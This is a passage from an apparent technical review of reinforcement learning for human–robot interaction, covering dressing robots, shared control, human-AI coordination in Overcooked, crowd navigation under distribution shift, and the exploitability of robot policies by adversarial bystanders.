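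The force penalty was difficult to set. With a weak penalty, the robot shoved the person or stretched the gown against their neck, but with a strong one from the start, it held the garment just out of reach, where no contact could occur, and never succeeded. Robots in crowds freeze for much the same reason, since doing nothing avoids every penalty. Clegg and colleagues therefore trained with the weak penalty until the robot and person could do the task, then continued with a stronger one. The share of episodes in which the force stayed below 50 newtons rose from 9% to 95% for a fully able person, but only from 33% to 65% for a person with weak muscles. Fifty newtons is about the weight of five kilograms, and a later study with real people stopped any trial in which the force reached 18 newtons.

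In the physical test, a PR2 put a gown sleeve on the arm of a humanoid robot instead of a person. The humanoid held a fixed pose with some simulated shaking. The PR2 succeeded in 18 of 20 trials with a straight arm and in all 20 with a bent elbow, and the force never exceeded 8.4 newtons. For this test, Clegg and colleagues trained only the PR2's policy, with a partner that tried to keep still. The results are good evidence that a dressing policy can move from simulation to hardware, but they provide little evidence about whether the cooperation learned in joint training would carry over to a person.

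### Dressing people who move

Later groups tested with people and did not use a trained partner. *One Policy to Dress Them All* (2023) describes a single policy that dressed 17 participants in various garments over 510 trials. The policy's input is a *point cloud*, the set of points in space that a depth camera measures on the arm and the garment. Each action moves and rotates the robot's gripper by a small amount. The reward is mainly the length of arm covered, with deductions for excessive force and for coming too close to the person. Training used motionless simulated arms in many poses, and participants also had to keep their arm still. The camera recorded the whole arm before dressing began, and the robot relied on that recording once the sleeve hid part of the arm.

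People who need help with dressing often cannot hold an arm up for long. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) could not train for moving arms in simulation because their simulator became unstable when cloth touched a moving limb. They instead started with a policy trained on still arms and used only the visible part of the arm as input. They then ran it on eight people who moved during dressing and recorded 192 trials.

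A simulator knows how far up the arm a sleeve has gone, but a camera image does not come with that number. To obtain a reward, Hao and colleagues showed pairs of images to a vision-language model, an AI system that answers questions about pictures, and asked which was closer to a fully dressed arm. They added an equal number of pairs labelled on the assumption that later images show more progress. From the 8,000 labels they trained a network that gives each image a score r, chosen so that

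probability that image A shows more progress than image B = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If two images score 2 and 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the first shows more progress. The reward was the score minus a penalty for force.

The policy then learned by *offline reinforcement learning*, which improves a policy using only trials already recorded. At this stage it also received the measured force, which scales and shifts the numbers that the network computes from the point cloud. Force helps because a small bend of the elbow under the cloth can snag the sleeve without changing the camera image. In a second simulator, the retrained policy covered 64% of the upper arm on average, compared with 36% for the original. A policy trained to imitate the recorded trials instead of learning from their rewards covered 45%, probably because many of those trials had gone badly.

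The final test consisted of 264 trials with twelve new participants. They made large movements during dressing, such as reaching for a pocket or scratching their head, and improvised in one condition. Over the 168 trials with the new policy, the sleeve covered 85% of the arm on average. Participants generally agreed that the force was appropriate and the process comfortable, and they rated two earlier methods lower. This is the strongest test with real people among the reinforcement-learning systems described here, but it did not match the conditions of home care. The participants were 21 to 39 years old and copied most of the movements from videos. They started moving only once the arm was partly in the sleeve, and the robot needed about a second for each step.

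Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dressing in Motion*, gave up reinforcement learning for dressing. They argue that good dressing is hard to specify in a reward function and that cloth on a body cannot yet be simulated faithfully. Their policy instead imitates expert demonstrations on still arms. A separate program adjusts for arm movement by tracking the patch of bare arm just beyond the sleeve's edge. It calculates how the patch has shifted and rotated, then applies the same change to the gripper's planned positions, up to a limit that prevents sudden jumps.

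The method doesn't need to explain why the arm moved or predict where it will go next, and it runs its correction more than 50 times a second. In a study with nine participants, three garments and six kinds of arm movement, Sun and colleagues report that it made more dressing progress and was more comfortable than the methods they compared it with.

### Taking an object from a person's hand

When a person hands an object to a robot, the robot has to reach for the moving object without gripping the person's fingers. Christen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-to-Robot Handovers from Point Clouds*, trained a robot arm to do this in simulation, using a model of a human hand that replays recorded movements of real people. The hand moves realistically but cannot respond to the robot. A real person holding out a cup may slow down, turn the handle towards the gripper or pull back if the robot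 approaches too fast, and the policy gets no practice with any of these reactions. Robots trained to move through crowds have the same gap when the pedestrians in their training cannot see them.

### Learned admittance and residual control

When a person and a robot move an object together, the robot's main decision is how readily to give way. With no spring in the admittance law, the damping D determines this. At the earlier setting of D = 20 N·s/m, a push of 10 N moves the arm at 0.5 m/s, which suits a long carry. At D = 80 N·s/m, the same push moves it at 0.125 m/s, which suits placing a part precisely.

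*Optimized Assistive Human–Robot Interaction Using Reinforcement Learning* (Modares et al., 2016) uses reinforcement learning to choose the parameters of such a control law, aiming to reduce both the task error and the person's effort. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* describes other controllers that adjust the damping D during the task according to measured power (force times speed). Power is positive when the person pushes the way the arm is already moving, so the controller can lower the damping, and negative when the person is trying to stop the arm.

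The human model here represents the person only as a source of force and leaves out their intent. This keeps the number of quantities to learn small, but a robot that measures only the force on its handle cannot distinguish a person steering towards the left shelf from one who has just stumbled. People also change the stiffness of their arm along with the force they apply, according to Yu's survey, so the best damping depends on how the person is adjusting at the same time.

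In residual designs, the network only corrects the conventional controller's command. Suppose the admittance law computes 0.5 m/s from the person's push, but the network has learned that this kind of push usually overshoots near the end of a carry. The network adds −0.1 m/s, and the arm moves at 0.4 m/s. Early in training, when the corrections are close to random, the arm still does roughly the right thing if the designer keeps them small, which matters when a person is holding the other end. Yu expects residual learning to become the most practical link between controllers with guarantees and freely learned policies. But the original controller's stability carries over only while the corrections stay small, and small corrections cannot fix a controller that is badly wrong.

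### Sharing the controls

In *shared autonomy*, a person and a robot steer the same machine at once. The oldest approach blends their commands:

command = (1 − w) × person's command + w × robot's command

Suppose a person steers left towards a cup at 0.4 m/s, while the robot has guessed a different cup and steers right at 0.4 m/s. Blending the two commands with a weight w of 0.25 on the robot's gives 0.2 m/s to the left, which is the direction the person wants but half the speed. Yu notes that blending helps least when the person's goal is most ambiguous. A robot can instead assign a probability to each possible goal and choose the action that helps most on average, but this requires a model of how people act when they have a given goal.

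Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning*, removed the model of goals. Their network learns from experience how to correct a person's commands, for instance when flying a drone. Tjomsland, Shafti and Faisal (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration via Deep Reinforcement Learning of Real-World Interactions*, point out that the work relied on simulated pilots to supply its many training samples. A robot that makes decisions without a human model can therefore still be trained on data generated by one. The packing robots that Tang and colleagues survey also trained with a simulated partner, one learned from recordings of people.

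Tjomsland and colleagues trained their robot with a real person instead of a simulated partner. A ball rolls on a tray held by an industrial robot arm and must get past obstacles to reach a target. The person controls the tray's tilt along one axis by tilting a small tray, which cameras track, and the robot controls the other axis. The robot receives six numbers as input: the ball's position and speed in two directions, and the two tilt angles. Each action sets a rotation speed for a fifth of a second. The robot loses 1 point per step and gains 10 when the ball reaches the target.

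Ten people each trained with the robot for about half an hour. The algorithm, soft actor-critic, stores every step and learns from it repeatedly. It made 60,000 adjustments to the network from 3,000 steps, only ten minutes of movement. Each participant then did the task with the robot and with a human expert. For five of the ten, the two scores did not differ significantly, while the other five did worse with the robot. Those five had reached the target at most once in the first 500 steps, so by then the robot had almost no examples of success to learn from.

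The experiment shows that a robot can learn a simple shared task from real people alone, in a time that people will accept. It does not show how much of the teamwork came from the robot's learning, because the participants were improving too, and in the first trial run a person reached the target while the robot was still acting at random. Tjomsland and colleagues also say the task was simple enough that the robot did not need to learn anything about the individual person.

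One way to use less of people's time is to let the robot practise alone first. Tao, Bowman and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learn Task First or Learn Human Partner First* with a simulated ball on a tilting beam whose pivot also slides up and down. The robot controlled either the tilt or the slide, and a person controlled the other with a joystick. The robot sensed the positions of the three parts and the person's action, and earned reward for keeping everything centred. The researchers trained it with PPO in three ways: alone and then with the person, with the person from the start on the easier parts, or with the person on everything at once.

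Solo practice produced the best-performing team, which also needed the fewest training rounds with a person. Practising the easier parts together took the fewest rounds overall. One of the two teams that tackled everything at once never learned the task. However, the study had only six participants, one per condition, so differences between conditions could just as well come from differences between people. Teams made 64% smaller errors on average when the robot controlled the tilt than when it controlled the other axis, whatever the order of training.

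### Shaking hands and playing games

Social behaviour needs little or no force and mistakes do less harm, so researchers can train social robots around the public. In *Robot gains social intelligence through multimodal deep reinforcement learning* (Qureshi et al., 2016), a humanoid robot learned from 14 days of encounters with people. It used camera and depth images to choose whether to wait, look towards someone, wave or offer its hand, and it received a reward when someone shook its hand. It also learned when not to reach out from encounters with people who ignored it.

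In *Training an Interactive Humanoid Robot Using Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cuayáhuitl, Couly and Olalainty (2016) taught a two-armed robot to play noughts and crosses while talking to its opponent. One network recognises the marks on the grid. A second takes in 57 numbers that describe the words just spoken and the moves so far, then picks one of 18 actions. Nine of these draw a mark, and the rest are remarks such as a greeting or "your turn".

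During play, the reward gives equal weight to how close the robot is to a win or draw and how closely it acts as people did in ten example conversations. A small deduction discourages long exchanges. At the end, the robot earns the same 5 points for a draw as for a win, and nothing for a loss.

The simulated opponent chose its replies at random, except that it never repeated a move. The robot won or drew up to 98% of its games against this opponent, but the opponent was weak and the robot always moved first. If both players move at random, the first player avoids losing about 71% of the time, and a player who makes no mistakes never loses. A random opponent seldom blocks a line or sets a trap, so the robot had little practice against either. Seven people tried the system and enjoyed it, but Cuayáhuitl and colleagues give no results for those games.

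### Do the methods that assume least come closest to use?

Yu ranks learned admittance controllers as closest to practical use and models of a rational partner as furthest from it. This ranking suggests that methods that assume less about the person are closer to practical use. Yu does not expect this to change as the field matures.

The dressing robots fit this pattern. Joint training uses the richest simulated person in this section, one that pursues the shared goal and adapts to the robot, but neither Assistive Gym nor Clegg and colleagues tested the resulting policies with people. The two systems that dressed moving people don't model a cooperative partner, and instead use force or camera readings to correct for the arm's movement as it happens. Tang and colleagues grade real-world success from level 0 (tested only in simulation) to level 5 (commercial products), with levels 1 and 2 for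 laboratory testing and levels 3 and 4 for real operating conditions. On this scale, the jointly trained policies belong at level 0 and the two systems for moving arms at level 1 or 2.

The virtual reality results complicate the rule, however. A model of a person who holds still and has a fixed height is very simple, but its assumptions are strong, and the Jaco's success fell to zero on three tasks when real people didn't match them. A simple model helps only if the robot can do its job without the missing detail. An admittance controller can, because the person continually guides and corrects the robot's arm, whereas a washing robot has to find the person's arm by itself. Engineers had also worked on admittance control for decades before anyone added learning, so part of its lead comes from that earlier work and from its easier job.

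Making few assumptions is not enough to bring a method into use. Tjomsland and colleagues' robot started with no model of people, but it remains a laboratory demonstration because each new partner has to spend half an hour training it. Yu adds that people's tendency to adapt to the robot undermines all of these methods, so combining two of them may protect a user less than their separate results suggest.

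The table sets out the learned systems for which participant numbers are available.

| System | Robot senses | Robot controls | Reward | Person in training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assistive Gym* and *Assistive VR Gym* | Own joints, force, position of the person's arm or head | Seven joint angles | Task progress, minus speed, force and spills | Simulated; still, or trained with the robot | 8 people in virtual reality, with policies trained on a still person |
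| Clegg and colleagues | Own joints, force, nearness of the body, person's joints | Joint angles | Sleeve progress, minus force, stretching and awkward poses | Simulated; trained with the robot, with impairments | No people; 40 trials on a humanoid robot |
| *One Policy to Dress Them All* | Point cloud of arm and garment | Gripper movement and rotation | Sleeve progress, minus force and closeness | Simulated still arms in many poses | 17 people, 510 trials |
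| Hao and colleagues | Point cloud and force | Gripper movement and rotation | Learned progress score, minus force | Simulated still arms, then recordings of 8 people | 12 people, 264 trials |
| Sun and colleagues | Point cloud and gripper position | Gripper position and orientation | None; imitates demonstrations | Demonstrations on still arms | 9 people |
| Tjomsland and colleagues | Ball position and speed, tray tilt | Tilt along one axis | −1 per step, 10 at the target | The real partner | 10 people |
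| Tao and colleagues | Ball, beam, slider and the person's action | Tilt or slide | Closeness of each part to its centre | The real partner, in some cases after solo practice | 6 people, one per condition |
| Cuayáhuitl and colleagues | Words spoken and moves made | Nine moves and nine remarks | Winning or drawing, and human-like dialogue | Simulated opponent with mostly random replies | 7 people, informally |

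## What happens when people behave differently from the simulated ones?

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it encounters in use. It can arise unintentionally, for example when people walk faster than the simulated ones or do the steps of a shared task in another order. The Jaco arm's failures with volunteers in virtual reality came mainly from a shift in body shape. Some of the clearest evidence on shifts in behaviour comes from a cooking game.

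### Cooking with an unfamiliar partner

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share one of five small kitchens. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. The kitchens test different kinds of coordination, from keeping out of each other's way in a cramped room to passing onions across a counter.

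Carroll and colleagues used PPO to train some agents by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself, and trained others within a population of agents. They also recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and fitted a neural network to half of the recordings so that it imitated how people play. They then used PPO to train a third kind of agent with this imitation as its partner. A second imitation, fitted to the other half of the recordings, was the test partner for all the agents.

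The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the imitated person. The imitated person is a weaker cook, but that explains only part of the drop, since an agent trained with that same partner scored much higher with it. Agents trained with the other imitation came closer to that higher score than the self-play agents did.

The self-play agents had learned habits that only their copies shared. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one. People used both, so an agent would wait for its partner to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents acted as if both players would move in one direction during each part of the task, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

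A more exact planner did not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues wrote one that computes a near-optimal plan for both cooks and recomputes it after every step. It scored much lower when paired with the imitated person, largely because it planned for a partner who moves more efficiently than people do. When they gave the planner the first imitation as its model and paired it with the second, it got stuck in loops. The planner treated its model as exact, so it failed on the differences between the two imitations, even though both came from recordings of the same kind of game.

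### Why cooperation makes a wrong expectation costly

Self-play has produced agents that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft without ever practising with people. Carroll and colleagues argue that competition protects those agents. Write R(a, b) for the agent's return when it does a and the person does b. An agent that plans for the strongest opponent expects the lowest return that its action allows, while an agent that plans for the ideal partner expects the highest. For any b that the person actually chooses,

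competition: R(a, b) ≥ min R(a, b′)

cooperation: R(a, b) ≤ max R(a, b′)

where the minimum and maximum run over everything the person could do. A surprise can therefore only help the competitive agent and only hurt the cooperative one. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a competitive agent picks a move that it expects to earn 3 points, its opponent makes a mistake, and it earns 7. A cooperative agent picks a move that would earn 8 with the right reply, its partner makes a different one, and the team earns 1, the worst result in the game. (The protection in competition depends on the agent having really planned for the strongest opponent. A network trained against its own copies may not have met one.)

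The argument carries over to robots that share a task, and in part to robots in crowds that count on people to step aside.

Sixty people then played with the agents online, each with only one kind of agent. The agents trained with imitated people scored best in three of the five kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. The advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by adapting to the agents. In the cramped room, for example, a self-play agent kept trying to take the same route to the serving hatch even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to keep clear of it. A patient with weak muscles may be less able to adapt to a machine in this way than someone playing a game.

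Agents trained with imitated people can also get stuck when a real person behaves unexpectedly. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes people playing with the released agents, some of them trained this way, in the cramped room, the simplest kitchen. If a person leaves plates on several counters, the agents stop making progress. They stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion, although they can perform every remaining step.

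A person may also want something different from what the simulated partners want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen that offers both onions and tomatoes, where tomato soup takes many extra moves. Partners trained to maximise points never make tomato soup, so an agent trained only with them disrupts the plans of a person who dislikes onions. Adding more high-scoring partners would not help, because none of them would choose tomatoes either.

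An agent's performance depends on the kitchen as well as the partner. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), five methods that train agents in a single kitchen, including methods that vary the training partners, failed in 100 newly generated kitchens. Carroll and colleagues had already suggested that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating.

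### Crowds that rush, follow another rule or walk in groups

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse navigation policies perform when the crowd changes, in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*. Their robot crosses a 12-by-12-metre area with 20 pedestrians, who follow ORCA during training. The tests change one thing at a time. In the first, a fifth of the pedestrians can walk at up to 2 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. In another, everyone follows the social-force model, and in the last, people walk in tight groups. The table gives the share of trips that reached the goal, from 1,250 test cases per condition. Results for the learned policies are averages over three separately trained copies of each.

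| Method | As in training | Some people rush | Social-force people | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-force robot | 15.6% | 12.2% | 12.1% | 2.6% |
| ORCA robot | 67.8% | 60.3% | 92.6% | 49.4% |
| Model-predictive control | 73.8% | 49.8% | 89.8% | 69.1% |
| SafeCrowdNav (learned) | 89.1% | 69.7% | 91.3% | 75.7% |
| CrowdNav++ (learned) | 86.1% | 73.2% | 92.5% | 81.8% |
| Yao: plain policy | 92.7% | 74.2% | 95.7% | 71.1% |
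| Yao: with uncertainty as input | 94.1% | 77.0% | 97.4% | 83.1% |
| Yao: full method, simple forecasts | 96.0% | 87.1% | 98.5% | 94.5% |
| Yao: full method, learned forecasts | 96.9% | 87.2% | 99.0% | 94.1% |

When pedestrians rushed, the two earlier learned policies did 13 and 19 percentage points worse, and the plain policy did 18 points worse. The full method did 9 or 10 points worse, which is a clear improvement, but the robot still collided with someone on about one trip in eight.

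Every method except the social-force robot did better among social-force pedestrians than in the crowd it was built or trained for. A policy that passes a test with a second pedestrian model may therefore have passed only because the new crowd was easier.

Testing only in familiar conditions can also hide differences between copies of the same system. The three copies of CrowdNav++ differed by less than a percentage point in the training crowd, but their success rates among groups had a standard deviation of 15 points. An engineer could not have used the results from the training crowd to choose which copy to put on the robot.

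### How conformal prediction tracks forecasting errors

Yao and colleagues' full method forecasts each person's position over the next few steps and keeps a running estimate of how wrong those forecasts are. It makes this estimate with *conformal prediction*, which puts a region around a forecast so that the region contains the true value at a chosen rate.

In the basic form of conformal prediction, an engineer collects past forecasts and measures how far each one missed. Suppose there are 19 such errors and the 18th smallest is 0.45 metres. A circle of that radius around the next forecast will contain the person at least 90% of the time. The method makes no assumption about how the forecaster works or how its errors are distributed. It does assume that the next error comes from the same source as the earlier ones, which no longer holds when the crowd starts to behave differently.

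*Adaptive conformal inference* removes this assumption by correcting the radius while the robot runs. After each step, the program checks whether the person ended up inside the circle and applies

new radius = old radius + γ × (miss − α)

Here miss is 1 if the person was outside the circle and 0 otherwise, α is the share of misses the designer accepts, and γ sets how quickly the radius changes. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1 metres, a miss widens the circle by 9 centimetres and a hit shrinks it by 1 centimetre. These changes cancel out when there is one miss for every nine hits, which is the 10% miss rate the designer accepts. The table shows an example in which a person speeds up at the second step.

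| Step | Radius | Forecast error | Person | New radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 m | 0.30 m | inside | 0.39 m |
| 2 | 0.39 m | 0.70 m | outside | 0.48 m |
| 3 | 0.48 m | 0.65 m | outside | 0.57 m |
| 4 | 0.57 m | 0.50 m | inside | 0.56 m |

The program keeps a separate radius for each person and each number of steps ahead. It also runs several versions with different values of γ, since a large γ makes the radius adjust quickly but also fluctuate. It picks among these versions at random, favouring those whose radii have recently fitted the errors best.

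The radius always adjusts late, because a forecast made five steps ahead can't be checked until five steps later. Someone who suddenly starts running will be outside the circle before it grows. The 10% miss rate is an average over time, and the misses may cluster when the robot most needs the circle to be right.

### How the radius becomes a training cost

The policy receives these radii as inputs, along with the forecasts. Adding the radii as inputs, with no other change, raised success only slightly when people rushed, from 74.2% to 77.0%. Most of the gain in that test came from a cost that uses the radii during training.

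Each person has a protected circle around their present position and further circles around their next few forecast positions. The radius of a forecast circle is the sum of the robot's radius, the person's radius and the conformal radius. At the start of the example, these are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 metres, so the circle has a radius of 1 metre, and a robot 0.9 metres from the forecast position intrudes by 0.1 metres. By the end of the fourth step, the circle's radius has grown to 1.16 metres, and a robot in the same position intrudes by 0.26 metres. The cost at each step is proportional to the deepest intrusion into any circle.

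Yao and colleagues do not subtract this cost from the reward at a fixed rate. They set a target for the total intrusion per episode, and the algorithm finds the rate that meets it. This is *constrained reinforcement learning*. A second value function predicts future cost, which gives each action a cost advantage C, and PPO replaces its usual advantage A with

(A − λC) / (1 + λ)

The weight λ rises while the robot exceeds its intrusion target and falls while it stays below it. Suppose cutting between two people has A = 1.5 and C = 2. With λ = 0.5, the combined advantage is about +0.33, so training makes the robot more likely to cut between them. If the robot keeps exceeding its target and λ reaches 1, the combined advantage falls to −0.25, and training makes the move less likely.

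The designer therefore chooses how much intrusion to tolerate, which is easier to reason about than a penalty weight. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a robot that follows one person through a crowd. The robot may lose that person if it takes a wide detour, so the method sets separate limits on following distance, intrusions on other pedestrians and closeness to obstacles.

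The added caution makes trips longer. In the familiar crowd, the full method with learned forecasts took 17.5 seconds per trip, compared with 12.9 for the plain policy, but it spent 2.7% of the time in the paths that people were about to take, compared with 10.6%. Simple forecasts, which assume that everyone keeps their present velocity, worked almost as well as the learned ones, so a good estimate of the error may matter more than a better forecast. But neither of the two reduced versions in the table combines the constraint with a fixed margin, so the results do not show how much of the benefit comes from adapting the radius and how much from staying further away.

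Yao and colleagues also ran the policy on a small wheeled robot outdoors, in sparse and dense crowds. They describe its behaviour as safe and plan larger real-world trials. They acknowledge that three altered crowds cannot represent all the ways people might differ.

### Practising with erratic pedestrians

A designer can also make the training crowd less predictable. Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, did this with SARL, the attention-based policy that practises among ORCA pedestrians. They gave each simulated person an unpredictability ρ and mixed random movement into their steps:

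movement = (1 − ρ) × ORCA's choice + ρ × random movement

At ρ = 0 the person follows ORCA exactly. Robots that met very erratic people from the start learned badly, so the maximum ρ began at zero and rose in stages to 0.5 over 12,000 episodes.

Pohland and colleagues also added a separate network that estimates each person's ρ from how they have moved, and changed the reward to penalise the robot for coming within ρ + 0.2 metres of a person. A predictable walker therefore gets 20 centimetres of clearance, and one with ρ = 0.5 gets 70.

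The policies were tested in 100 scenarios with up to 20 pedestrians, each of whom was controlled by ORCA or CADRL or walked in a straight line. None of these pedestrians moved at random, so the test shows whether training with artificial noise helps with other kinds of unfamiliar behaviour.

| Policy | Trips with a collision | Total collisions | Time in personal space |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARL | 26% | 153 | 17.0% |
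| Trained with erratic pedestrians | 13% | 39 | 13.5% |
| Also estimates unpredictability | 20% | 84 | 13.1% |
| Also keeps further from unpredictable people | 11% | 28 | 10.8% |

The full method cut total collisions by 82% compared with SARL across all 100 trips. Counting total collisions makes the improvement look larger, because SARL averaged about six collisions on each trip that had any. The share of trips with a collision fell by 58%. In the tenth of trips where the robot spent the most time in people's personal space, the share of time it spent there fell from 47.6% to 31.3%.

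Most of the improvement came from the erratic training crowd alone. Adding the estimate without changing the reward doubled the number of collisions, perhaps because the network learned patterns that hold only for random noise. The full method had collisions on two fewer of the 100 trips than the policy trained with only the erratic crowd, which is too small a difference to mean much. However, it kept more distance from people and took more direct routes in difficult cases.

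Pohland and colleagues tried several fixed margins among erratic pedestrians. With no margin the robot often hit people, and with margins above 10 centimetres it often ran out of time. A margin that depends on the person avoids some of this trade-off, though they note that it helps less in tight places. On a physical TurtleBot, the full policy kept further from people who stood still or stopped, behaviour that ORCA pedestrians never showed in training. They did not test zigzagging people, because the robot processed images too slowly and had a narrow field of view.

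### Crowds denser than in training

A crowd can also be unfamiliar just because it has more people. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained policies in a simulated space of three by three metres with 11 to 16 pedestrians, then tested them with up to 21. With 21 pedestrians, the density is 2.3 people per square metre, more than twice that of the dining hall where Trautman worked. The table gives the share of trips that reached the goal without a collision.

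| Method | 11 people | 15 people | 17 people | 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' policy | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 86.4% |
| Same policy, no limit on neighbours | 96.2% | 94.8% | 25.4% | 2.0% |
| ORCA | 95.2% | 92.8% | 87.8% | 74.8% |
| SARL | 47.0% | 34.0% | 28.0% | 9.8% |

SARL succeeded on fewer than half of its trips even at crowd densities it had trained on, so the extra people explain only part of its poor result.

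The failure in the second row comes from how the program rescales its inputs and has little to do with how people behave. The policy network has a fixed number of input slots, filled with the nearest person first, and empty slots hold a placeholder. As is usual, the program rescales each input by the average and spread it had in training. Training included at most 16 people, so the 17th slot always held the placeholder and had almost no spread. When a 17th person arrives, the rescaled input takes a value that never occurred in training, and success falls from 94.8% to 25.4%. No test with 16 people or fewer could have revealed the fault, since the two versions score exactly the same with up to 15.

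Zhang and colleagues fixed this by filling a fixed number of slots with the nearest people, however dense the crowd. People further away appear only in summary figures, such as how many are within a given distance. They also reduced the penalty for closeness as more people surrounded the robot, so that the robot wouldn't freeze. With 21 people, this scaling raised the success rate from 80.4% to 86.4%. All of these results come from simulations in which pedestrians follow written rules.

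### Replaying real people or modelling them

A designer can use recordings of real pedestrians instead of distorting a pedestrian model. In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used walking-tour videos from cities around the world. They extracted a map of the walkable area and the path of every visible pedestrian from each clip, which gave them 6,075 training episodes from about 34 hours of video. In the simulator, the robot moves freely through the mapped street while the pedestrians repeat their recorded paths.

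Wang and colleagues compared this replay with two kinds of simulated people in the same streets, both of which react to the robot. One kind follows the social-force model, and the other follows Trajectron++, a network they trained on the recorded paths to forecast how people move. Wang and colleagues tested each policy with all three kinds of pedestrian on videos from other cities, then in Arena, an independent simulator whose pedestrians follow a social-force model.

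| People in training | Test: replayed | Test: social force | Test: learned model | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social force | 75.6% | 88.7% | 75.5% | 58.1% |
| Learned model | 90.0% | 93.3% | 91.3% | 70.0% |
| Replayed | 91.4% | 93.4% | 91.9% | 81.2% |

The policy trained with social-force people did worst in every test, even among social-force people. A true best response to them should have been hard to beat there, so training evidently did not find one. This is probably because social-force pedestrians step aside, which gives the robot little practice at avoiding people, while replayed pedestrians walk straight through any robot in their way.

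The learned model nearly matched replay on the held-out videos but fell 11 points behind in Arena. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a model smooths away rare movements and that its errors build up as it runs. The Arena results come from 160 scenarios, so the gap between replay and the learned model is less certain than the one between replay and social force. On a four-legged robot, with people walking through scripted encounters, the replay policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials and the learned-model policy in 15 of 20, a difference that could be due to chance.

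Like the recorded hands in the handover training, replayed people cannot react to the robot, so it gets no practice with people who make way or change course because of it. They still make way for the person who filmed them, even when the robot is somewhere else. The reconstruction is also imperfect. When Wang and colleagues sent a simulated robot along the camera's path, the simulator counted a collision with a pedestrian in 21% of episodes, although the person filming had presumably hit no one.

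### A pedestrian who stands in the way

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Structured Graph Network for Constrained Robot Crowd Navigation with Low Fidelity Simulation*, trained a robot in a simulated crowd where 80% of the people ignored it and 20% avoided it. If everyone had avoided the robot, it could have learned to force its way through. The 20% who reacted kept the simulation somewhat like a real crowd.

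Liu and colleagues then ran the policy on a TurtleBot among pedestrians in a university building. They report that it reached its goals without collisions both when people reacted to it and when they ignored it, though they don't say how many trials they ran. The robot failed when people deliberately blocked its path. They explain that nobody in the simulator had behaved this way, and describe the policy as overfitted to the simulated people. A pedestrian who ignores the robot soon walks out of its way, but one who is trying to block it can step in front of it each time it changes course.

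## Why can a bystander disable a robot without touching it?

A bystander can stop a robot without getting in its way. The people who defeated Liu and colleagues' TurtleBot stood in its path, which would hinder any robot. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to load boxes onto a cart while a simulated person moved about on the other side of a road that neither could cross. When the person loitered near the edge of the map, robots froze, sometimes until time ran out. The person's position didn't affect the task, but the robots' networks took it as an input, and the person they had trained with covered only part of the map.

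### How much return a policy can lose

The *victim* is the trained, fixed robot policy that an adversary tries to make fail. Write J(π, h) for the victim's average return when it follows policy π and the person follows policy h, and h₀ for the human model it trained with. The victim's *exploitability* is the return it loses with the worst possible person:

exploitability = J(π, h₀) − min J(π, h)

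where the minimum runs over every policy the person could follow.

In the corridor example, the robot that learned to keep north gets an average return of 8 with the pedestrian it trained with. The worst pedestrian for this robot always keeps north and reduces its return to −10, so its exploitability is 18. A robot that always stops and waits gets 4 with every pedestrian, so its exploitability is zero, but 4 is only half of what the first robot gets with its training pedestrian. Low exploitability is therefore useful only if the ordinary return is also good.

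Researchers cannot test every policy a person could follow, so they train an *adversarial policy*, which learns to lower the victim's return by acting in the shared environment, and measure how far the return falls. That drop is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, the most return it could lose this way. If an adversary cuts the return from 8 to −3, the exploitability is at least 11, and a better search might find a larger loss. A search that finds nothing may have been too weak. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *Adversarial Policies*, although they use "exploitability" for the victim's result against its worst opponent rather than for the loss.

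Exploitability also includes losses that no robot could avoid. For example, every policy fails if a person stands in the only doorway for a whole episode. Gleave and colleagues note that even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a cooperative activity such as driving, so they studied competitive games. Lim and Soh avoid the problem by using a road where a robot that ignored the person would earn the same return whatever the person did. Any loss the person causes there is therefore a fault in the policy.

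### What each kind of attacker controls

Surveys usually sort attacks by the part of the learning system they interfere with. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) sorts them by state, action, model and reward. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. For a robot that works around people, what the attacker has to control matters more than which part is attacked. Rewriting the rewards or the network's weights requires access to the robot's software, while a bystander controls only their own body.

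*Random disturbance* involves no attacker. For example, Pohland and colleagues' erratic pedestrians take some steps at random, regardless of what the robot will do next.

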